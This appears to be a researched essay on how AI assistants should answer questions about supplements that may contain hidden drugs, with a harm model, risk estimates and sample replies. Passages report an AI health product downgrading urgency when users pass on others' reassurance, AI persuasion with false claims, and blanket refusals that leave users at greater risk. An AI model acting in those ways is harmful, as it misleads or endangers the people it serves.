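*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that assistants should take a history before giving advice, as doctors do. It cites a classic study of 80 new patients at an outpatient clinic. For 66 of them, the diagnosis the doctor made from the referral letter and the patient's history, before any examination or test, agreed with the final diagnosis.

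The largest recent trial of a chatbot that works through a planned conversation supports the idea only indirectly. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a study offered to 5,960 US adults on the Google Health App. Participants prepared for a doctor's appointment using either an ordinary chatbot with minimal instructions or one of two versions that followed set steps. Clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient's own health. Medical safety was similarly high in all groups. People who used the structured versions were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask.

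Participants answered the survey straight after the conversation, so we don't know whether they later asked their doctors better questions. But the design addresses the problem Bean and colleagues found, and it could work for supplements too. Many people who should mention a heart medicine would presumably do so if the assistant asked.

An assistant also has to be careful with reassurance that users pass on from other people. *LLMs for Medical Consultation* cites a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, in which some case descriptions included friends or relatives who played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, this raised the odds of a change in the advice about 12-fold (plausible range about 4 to 37), and most changes were toward less urgent care. People who ask about supplements often have similar reassurance, such as "my brother takes these and he's fine". If the product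 contains a hidden drug, the brother's experience is very weak evidence that it is safe for the user, because he may not take nitrates and his packet may have contained a different dose.

Citations let users check a warning, but users may still miss mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 decisions about skin conditions before and after seeing advice from an AI model. The researchers didn't tell them in advance that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. The advice made the physicians more accurate overall, but it also led them to rely on the model when they shouldn't have. A worried buyer probably has more trouble spotting errors than a physician does, and a link to a seller's page may falsely reassure him.

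### Can a conversation with an AI change behaviour?

The chatbots in the medical trials were meant to inform people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI can persuade them. In the experiment closest to real behaviour, people chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, chatted with a professional fundraiser, or had an unrelated chat. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence.

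About four and a half months later, the researchers offered the same people a new chance to donate, and neither the AI nor the fundraisers still had any detectable effect on what they gave. A short-lived effect may be enough for someone who is thinking of taking a pill tonight. That it fades matters more for someone who could buy the pill at the same petrol station every week.

Giving up a supplement is also harder than giving away part of a small bonus, because the user may have paid $30 for it and wants the advertised effect. The experiment shows that a text conversation with an AI can change what people do with real money, but we can't infer from it how many people would throw away a pill.

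The AI's advantage in the team's experiments on political opinions seems to have come from how much information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to short messages at human typing speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than elite debaters who had trained against it.

This doesn't mean that a warning should contain 37 facts. Someone's opinion of a policy can shift even if he forgets every argument, but a man on nitrates needs to remember one fact. The medical trials suggest that people struggle to find the important point in a long answer.

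False claims were also about as persuasive as true ones, and people largely couldn't tell them apart. An assistant that exaggerated the danger of a slimming pill might therefore frighten more people into giving it up, but an assistant that repeated a seller's claims would be persuasive too. Users can't be expected to catch these errors, so the assistant's developer is responsible for accuracy.

### From the label to the chat

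Many label warnings fail because people don't read them. This should be less of a problem in a chat, where the user has asked a question and is waiting for the answer. The FDA disclaimer's poor record is therefore weak evidence against a clear warning in the first lines of a reply. It is stronger evidence against a standard caution at the end, which users have probably learned to skip too.

A label also has to use the same words for everyone. It can warn people who take nitrates, but a man whose tablets are called isosorbide mononitrate may not realise that this includes him. As an invented example, suppose 100 men on nitrates read such a warning, 60 recognise their own medicine in it, and half of those 60 decide not to take the pill. The warning stops 30 men. An assistant that asks what they take and recognises the medicine for them could reach all 100. If half of them listened, it would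 stop 50, and the extra 20 would all come from asking, which a label can't do.

Tailoring a warning helps much less when someone already knows the risk and wants the product anyway. In Whisenhunt and colleagues' study, the women who worried most about their bodies understood that slimming products could harm them. A more personal warning might have persuaded some of them, or it might only have repeated what they knew. An assistant can at least find out whether a user already knows the risk. If the user replies "I know, but I need to lose ten kilos by June", another fact about blood pressure is unlikely to change his mind.

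## What should a good answer contain?

A good answer about a pill that may contain a hidden drug opens with a direct reply, names the likely drug and asks whether the user takes any medicines that would make that drug dangerous. This answer prevents more harm than a refusal if it stops more of the people at risk from taking the pill. A simple model illustrates the comparison.

### Counting harmful exposures

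Suppose 1,000 men are about to take a sexual enhancement pill and ask an assistant whether it's safe. The men in most danger are those who take a nitrate and whose pill contains sildenafil or a similar drug. The expected number of them who go on to take the pill is:

harmful exposures = *N* × *a* × *m* × (1 − *d*)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *N* | Number of people asking | 1,000 | Assumed, a round number |
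| *a* | Adulteration rate | 0.4 | Assumed, near the middle of the 14% to 70% range from the surveys |
| *m* | Share taking a medicine that clashes with the hidden drug | 0.05 | Assumed |
| *d* | Share the answer deters | 0 to begin with | Assumed, because nobody has measured it |

If the answer deters nobody, there are 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 20 harmful exposures, meaning men who combine the two drugs. Nobody knows how many of the 20 would have a heart attack.

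The value of *m* could easily be wrong. *Prevalence of Angina Pectoris* found that 1.8% of US men had diagnosed angina in 2023, which would give about 7 exposures. An older survey of eight UK general practices, *Gender differences in the clinical management of patients with angina pectoris*, found nitrate-treated angina in 3.7% of patients aged 30 and over, which would give about 15. Doctors may prescribe nitrates less often now. In Germany, prescriptions of long-acting nitrates fell from 233 million daily doses in 2011 to 53 million in 2020 (Miller, May and colleagues, 2023, *Evidence for benefits and risks of tadalafil as a non-prescription medicine*).

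But men who can't take Viagra have a reason to try "natural" pills, so nitrate users may be more common among men who ask about these pills than in the population. In the UK survey, 94% of the angina patients were 50 or over, so the 5% figure is far too high for students and may be too low for men in their seventies.

The formula also assumes that nitrate users buy the same pills as everyone else. If they buy more often from pharmacies, where fewer pills contain hidden drugs, there would be fewer than 20 exposures.

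### When would refusing work better?

The next table compares the three replies. The shares deterred are all invented.

| Reply | Assumed share of nitrate users deterred | Harmful exposures left |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket refusal | 20% | 16 |
| Neutral information | 0% | 20 |
| Risk-flagging | 50% | 10 |

*N*, *a* and *m* are the same for all three replies, so they don't affect which reply does best. A refusal leaves fewer harmful exposures than a specific warning only if it deters more of the people at risk. This is true whether 14% or 70% of the pills contain a drug.

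Replies should be compared by how many harmful exposures they prevent, not by how many people they deter overall. Suppose a refusal deters 20% of 1,000 men, or 200. A warning deters half of the 50 nitrate users but only 10% of the other 950, or 120 men in total. The refusal deters more men, but it leaves 16 harmful exposures while the warning leaves 10, because the warning gives nitrate users a reason that applies to them.

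Assistants also make mistakes. Suppose a correct answer deters half of nitrate users, a refusal deters 20%, and wrong reassurance deters nobody. An assistant would then have to wrongly reassure 60% of nitrate users before refusing worked as well, because correct answers to the other 40% would still deter 20% of the total. The break-even error rate is probably lower, because false reassurance may also persuade men who were hesitating.

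The model doesn't include what happens to men who take the pill anyway. A man who read the warning can tell an ambulance crew what he may have taken, but a man who got a refusal probably can't. So even if both replies deterred the same number of men, the warning would probably prevent more harm.

Researchers could estimate *d* by randomly giving people one of the three replies. By the usual statistical standards, they would need about 40 nitrate users per group to reliably detect a difference between 20% and 50%. If 5% of those who ask take nitrates, that means recruiting about 800 people per group. Researchers couldn't ethically let a man on nitrates take a suspect pill, so they would have to ask participants what they intended to do and then warn them all.

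### The cost of false alarms

A warning can also make people give up a product that contains no hidden drug. If it deters users of clean and tainted products equally, the number who give up a clean product for each harmful exposure prevented is:

(1 − *a*) ÷ (*a* × *m*)

For the enhancement pills, that is 0.6 ÷ 0.02, or 30 men. Each loses the price of the pill and any benefit the herbs might have had, which is probably small.

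Suppose that 0.5% of vitamin D products contain a hidden drug and that 5% of users take a medicine that interacts harmfully with that drug. Both figures may be too high. At those rates, a general warning would lead about 4,000 people to give up a clean product for each harmful exposure it prevented. Some of them would be taking vitamin D on a doctor's advice, so the warning could easily do more harm than good.

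### What goes into the answer

The first sentence should answer the question, because people often miss the important point in a long reply. Depending on the product and the user, the answer might be "No, don't take it", "I can't call it safe" or "Yes, for most adults."

The answer should then give the risk for that type of product and say how uncertain it is. For a sexual enhancement pill, an assistant could say that laboratories have found hidden drugs in anywhere from about one in seven to seven in ten products, and that pills sold singly at petrol stations are at the high end. It should also name the likely drug.

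The most important question is which medicines the user takes and what heart conditions he has, because no other answer is likely to change the estimated risk as much. Before asking, an assistant using the model's values would put a man's chance of a harmful exposure at 0.4 × 0.05, or 2%. If he says he takes a nitrate, the chance rises to 40%. If he reliably says he doesn't, it drops close to zero, apart from the risk from poppers, a few other medicines and nitroglycerin given in an emergency.

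The wording matters because many people don't know that their medicine is a nitrate. Miller and colleagues describe a proposed warning for the box of non-prescription tadalafil that identifies nitrates as medicines for chest pain or heart failure. The leaflet inside would name the medicines, including glyceryl trinitrate (another name for nitroglycerin) and isosorbide mononitrate. An assistant can give both the uses and the names in one sentence. The expert panel thought the warning on the box was enough, partly because so few Germans take nitrates, but that doesn't show how many nitrate users would realise the warning applies to them.

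Some men have undiagnosed heart disease. Viagra Connect is a version of sildenafil that UK pharmacies sell without a prescription. The MHRA, the UK medicines regulator, advises against it for men who get chest pain or become very breathless when they walk briskly for 20 minutes or climb two flights of stairs. An assistant can ask about these symptoms even if the user has never seen a heart specialist.

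The assistant should also ask whether the user takes a PDE5 inhibitor such as Viagra or Cialis. In the Japanese survey *Are There Adverse Events after the Use of Sexual Enhancement Nutrition Supplements*, about 10% of people who used sexual enhancement supplements also used PDE5 inhibitors, or counted them as supplements. Someone who takes both could get a double dose if the supplement contains a hidden PDE5 inhibitor.

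An assistant should give the warning in the same message as its question about the user's medicines, because the user may never reply. For example, it can say, "If you take a nitrate for your heart, don't take this pill. Do you take any heart medicines?"

Sanofi is testing a similar approach. *Actual Use Trial of Tadalafil 5 mg* describes a four-month study of non-prescription Cialis (tadalafil) in which men must complete a health survey. The study is meant to show whether they can correctly decide if the drug suits them. If the survey stops most men who shouldn't take tadalafil from using it, that would be good evidence for asking about health first, although a chatbot can't make anyone answer.

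The user also needs a safer way to get what he wants, or he may go back to the supplement. For many men with erection problems, that is a known dose of a PDE5 inhibitor from a pharmacist or doctor who has checked their other medicines. Miller and colleagues report that between 47% and 81% of European men with erectile dysfunction don't seek medical help, often out of embarrassment. But up to half of first conversations about treatment in Britain and Spain now take place in pharmacies, so "ask a pharmacist" may be easier advice to follow than "see your doctor".

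An assistant should recommend a registered pharmacy, not just "real Viagra", because counterfeit pills can contain anywhere from none to twice the stated amount of the drug, according to studies cited by Miller and colleagues. It should also warn the user not to combine the supplement with prescribed sildenafil. The NHS's *Cautions with other medicines* warns that nobody can say whether herbal remedies and supplements are safe to take with the drug.

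If the assistant can search the web, it should look up the exact product name itself. A herbal-sounding name doesn't mean a product is free of drugs. FDA's *Primal Herbs Volume may be harmful due to hidden drug ingredient* (2025) reports that the agency found sildenafil in the product, which was sold on the brand's own website. If a search finds nothing, the assistant can point out that FDA says it can't test every product.

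Finally, the user should know which symptoms need urgent help. Upjohn's *Package leaflet* (2024), which comes with Viagra in Britain, tells users to get help immediately for chest pain, a seizure, sudden vision loss or signs of a serious allergic reaction. It also tells them to contact a doctor immediately about an erection lasting more than four hours. Someone who takes a hidden dose of the same drug gets no leaflet, so the assistant has to give this advice.

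Few replies need all of this at full length.

### A man who takes nitrates

A 62-year-old man has bought a single "herbal" pill at a petrol station. He mentions that he takes isosorbide mononitrate for angina and asks whether the pill is safe. A good answer might be:

> No, please don't take it. Pills like this often contain sildenafil, the drug in Viagra, even when the label lists only herbs. Taking sildenafil with your isosorbide mononitrate could make your blood pressure drop dangerously. If you've already taken one, call a poison centre (1-800-222-1222 in the US) or a doctor now, before your next dose of the nitrate. If you have chest pain or feel faint, call 911 and tell them about the pill and your heart medicine. Don't stop your heart medicine to use the pill. Your doctor or pharmacist can suggest treatments for erections that don't interact with nitrates.

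He has already answered the question about medicines, so the assistant asks whether he has taken the pill. He can ask a doctor about injections or a vacuum pump, which the doctor can consider for a man who can't take PDE5 inhibitors. Drug Topics (2026) mentions injections for men in whom those drugs don't work.

If the assistant refused, it might tell him only, "Please talk to your doctor."

An assistant that answered neutrally might describe the herbs on the label, add that "side effects are usually mild" and end with "Check with your doctor if you take other medicines."

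The table shows what each reply leaves out.

| Part of the answer | Refusal | Neutral answer | Good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reply | Omitted | Omitted, and "usually mild" sounds like a yes | Included |
| Risk of a hidden drug | Omitted | Omitted | Included, without a percentage |
| Danger with his nitrate | Omitted | Omitted, although he named the medicine | Included |
| Whether he has already taken the pill | Omitted | Omitted | Included |
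| Safer route | Only "talk to your doctor" | Only "check with your doctor" | Included |
| How to check the product | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted on purpose |
| When to seek help | Omitted | Omitted | Included |

The good answer doesn't explain how to check the product because no check he can do would make the pill safe enough for him. It also gives no percentage, since he should avoid the pill whether the chance of a hidden drug is 14% or 88%.

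The refusal and the neutral answer both mention a doctor, but neither gives him a reason to call one before he takes the pill.

### A student asking about a fat burner

A 20-year-old student wants to lose weight before the summer and asks about a fat burner from a website. The advertisement calls it clinically proven and safe. Lindsey and colleagues give "Clinically proven fat burner for healthy and safe weight loss" as an example of a potentially misleading claim. The assistant could reply:

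> I wouldn't take it. When laboratories tested weight-loss supplements, they found hidden drugs in between 10% and 50% of them, depending on what they bought and where. The most common was sibutramine, which came off the US market because it can cause heart attacks and strokes in people with heart disease. Do you have a heart condition or high blood pressure, or take any medicines, especially antidepressants or ADHD medicines? If you've already started taking it, I'd stop now. Chest pain, fainting or trouble breathing needs a 911 call, and a racing or irregular heartbeat needs prompt medical care. Your campus health service can help you work out whether losing weight would be good for you and what works. If you paste the label here, I can check it for risky stimulants, but I can't rule out ones it doesn't list.

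The student probably doesn't take nitrates, so a nitrate warning would waste the answer's most important lines. Sibutramine can react dangerously with antidepressants, and a hidden stimulant could add to an ADHD medicine's effects on the heart.

The assistant should question whether the student needs to lose weight, because some people who ask about fat burners are already at a healthy weight. If the student mentions skipping meals or vomiting, the assistant should turn to that, since an eating disorder may be more dangerous than the pill.

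### Someone asking about vitamin D

A woman asks whether she can take 1,000 IU of vitamin D a day through the winter. She bought it at a supermarket.

> Yes, that's a safe dose for most adults. The usual upper limit is 4,000 IU a day from all sources, including any multivitamin or cod liver oil you take that contains vitamin D. It's best to ask a doctor or pharmacist first if you have kidney disease, have had kidney stones or high calcium, or take digoxin or a thiazide water tablet.

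This answer doesn't mention hidden drugs. The sentence "Supplements often contain undeclared prescription drugs" is true of some types of product, but it would mislead her by suggesting that her vitamin D is about as risky as a slimming pill. FDA's flyer on tainted supplements lists six types of product, and vitamins aren't among them.

If she asks directly about hidden drugs, the assistant should tell her that the risk seems very low but that researchers have rarely measured it. The answer should also change if the seller promises that the capsule will melt fat or stop joint pain within a day, because it is then a slimming or pain product, even if the label lists a vitamin.

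### Chest pain after taking a pill

A man writes that he took a "male enhancement" capsule two hours ago and now has chest pain. The assistant should skip the survey figures and any questions:

> Call 911 or your local emergency number now. Don't drive yourself. Tell them, "I took a sexual enhancement pill two hours ago. It may contain Viagra or Cialis." Say this even if the label lists only herbs. Don't take nitroglycerin unless the emergency team knows about the pill and tells you to. Sit down, half upright, and rest. Have the packet and a list of your medicines ready for the crew.

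Monterey County EMS's protocol *Chest Pain Suspected Cardiac Origin* (2025) lets ambulance crews in the Californian county help a patient take his own nitroglycerin if his systolic blood pressure is above 110, but forbids it if he has used "erectile dysfunction medications" in the past 48 hours. A man who believes he took ginseng would say no if asked about such medications, so he needs to tell the crew about the pill himself.

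The blood-pressure check may not protect him either. A man who started at 115 would pass the check, but the average fall in Webb and colleagues' nitroglycerin trial would then take his pressure down to about 79.

Telling the crew about a pill that turns out to contain no drug is much safer than keeping quiet about one that does, because silence could lead to a collapse. An unnecessary warning might mean worse pain for a while if the crew hold back the nitroglycerin, but they or the hospital can treat the pain with morphine or fentanyl. Rao also reports that pain relief, including nitrates, hasn't been shown to improve outcomes for heart-attack patients.

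He should tell the crew about the pill even if he took it a few days ago, because FDA has found tadalafil alongside sildenafil in such products. After a fourfold dose of tadalafil, he would need to wait roughly three and a half days before taking a nitrate. An assistant could suggest mentioning any such pill taken in the past four days.

The assistant should leave the decision about aspirin to the emergency team. The Monterey protocol includes aspirin for suspected heart attacks, but aspirin can be dangerous for someone who is bleeding or allergic to it, and the dispatcher can ask about both.

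The NHS page on sildenafil tells people who have taken too much to call 111, its non-emergency number. An assistant that passed this advice on to a man with chest pain would delay the ambulance. If he had taken a fat burner instead, he should still call an ambulance, but tell the crew that the product may contain a hidden stimulant.

### A user who will buy it anyway

Some people will still want to take the supplement after reading the warning. An assistant can clearly advise against it once, then help them reduce the danger. Operation Supplement Safety, the US military's programme, similarly tells service members who choose to use a supplement to look for an independent certification seal.

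Persuading buyers to use safer shops could prevent most harmful exposures in the model. Suppose 1,000 determined buyers go to petrol stations and similar shops, where 88% of the sexual enhancement products in the Sacramento survey contained a drug. Assuming 5% of them take nitrates, there would be 44 harmful exposures. If the assistant persuaded all 1,000 to buy from pharmacies, health stores or supermarkets instead, where the rate was 7%, there would be about 3.5. A warning would have to deter 92% of the petrol-station buyers to prevent as many.

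These figures come from one city, and not everyone would follow the advice. Still, it may be easier to persuade a man to buy from a different shop than to give up the idea altogether.

The assistant could also tell a man who doesn't take nitrates that he shouldn't combine the pill with poppers, riociguat, prescribed sildenafil or a second supplement. He should keep the packet and tell someone what he has taken. For a man on nitrates, the advice stays the same however often he asks, because a suspect pill isn't a reasonable risk for him, wherever it was sold and whether or not it was sealed.

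A user may offer to take only half a serving. An assistant shouldn't agree to this as a safety measure, because the dose of any hidden drug would still be unknown. By Asteggiano and colleagues' rough estimate, even half a 10-gram serving of one herbal liquid would supply more than two and a half times the usual maximum dose of sildenafil.

If the user wants something stronger, the assistant shouldn't help find products labeled "for research use only". Lindsey and colleagues describe these as unapproved drugs that anyone can buy and that companies market to consumers despite the label. Sellers name the drug in these products instead of hiding it, but its safe dose may be unknown.

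### A minor

Teenagers also ask about fat burners and muscle builders, and in some places shops can't legally sell them these products. According to Mayer (2024), a state senator who sponsored the law, New York's ban on selling weight-loss and muscle-building supplements to people under 18 took effect on April 22, 2024, and requires shops and delivery sellers to check ages. Fortune (2024) reports that the law exempts protein powders and shakes unless they contain another weight-loss or muscle-building ingredient, and that Colorado passed a law against selling diet pills to minors.

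An assistant usually can't verify a user's age, but it can notice when someone mentions a school year or hiding a parcel from their parents. In that case, it shouldn't recommend a product, suggest a dose or explain how to get around an age check. It should still give the warning, because a 15-year-old may already have the capsules. A reply might begin, "Please don't take these. Some contain hidden drugs that can affect your heart, and they aren't meant for anyone under 18. Have you taken any yet?"

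If the answer is yes, the teenager should call a poison centre, with a parent or another trusted adult if possible. An assistant can reassure a worried teenager that the New York law isn't aimed at them, because it lets the state fine the businesses that sell the products. Knowing this may make it easier for the teenager to tell a doctor or parent the truth.

The assistant should also ask what the teenager hopes to change. Someone who wants to get stronger for football may be happy with advice on food, sleep and training. If a girl of normal weight wants to lose ten kilos, the assistant should gently encourage her to talk to a parent, school nurse or doctor, and shouldn't give her a diet plan in place of the pill.

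When someone asks about a sexual enhancement pill, the assistant can be brief and matter-of-fact. According to Upjohn's leaflet, people under 18 should not take Viagra. A boy who asks about such a pill may be worried about something that is normal at his age, and a lecture about sex would probably put him off asking anyone else.

### An assistant run by a supplement seller

A shop's chatbot has a conflict of interest, because the most useful answer may lose the sale. The shop benefits from neutral information, because every statement about ginseng can be true and the customer may still buy the pill.

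But the seller also has more to lose than an independent assistant's developer. In its flyer, FDA tells shops and distributors that they are legally responsible for making sure their products aren't tainted. Those that sell tainted products can be criminally charged, have their stock seized and be forced to give up their profits. A shop with good reason to think its pills contain sildenafil should have them tested or stop selling them, not just add a warning to its chatbot.

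The chatbot should make clear that the seller runs it, and should give the same warning about nitrates as any other assistant. It shouldn't call a product "drug-free" unless an independent laboratory has tested that lot for the relevant drugs, including analogues. If the seller's instructions forbid it to discuss hidden drugs, it should at least tell customers that it can't advise on the product's safety and to ask an independent pharmacist. No instruction should stop it from sending someone with chest pain to the emergency services.

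Unlike a general assistant, a seller's assistant may also be able to look up which lot a customer received, compare it with a recall and contact everyone else who bought it. If a customer describes a serious reaction, it should pass the message to a person straight away, because the company may have only 15 days to report the reaction to FDA.

A shop's description of a product can also have legal consequences. *New York weight loss supplement law has stakeholders scrambling* explains that a product could fall under the state's ban if a shop's website lists it under "weight loss", even if its label makes no weight-loss claim. Each violation can cost up to $500. Courts might treat a chatbot's recommendation the same way, though the article discusses only website categories. A shop would be wise to have the assistant check a customer's age before it suggests anything for losing weight or building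 muscle.
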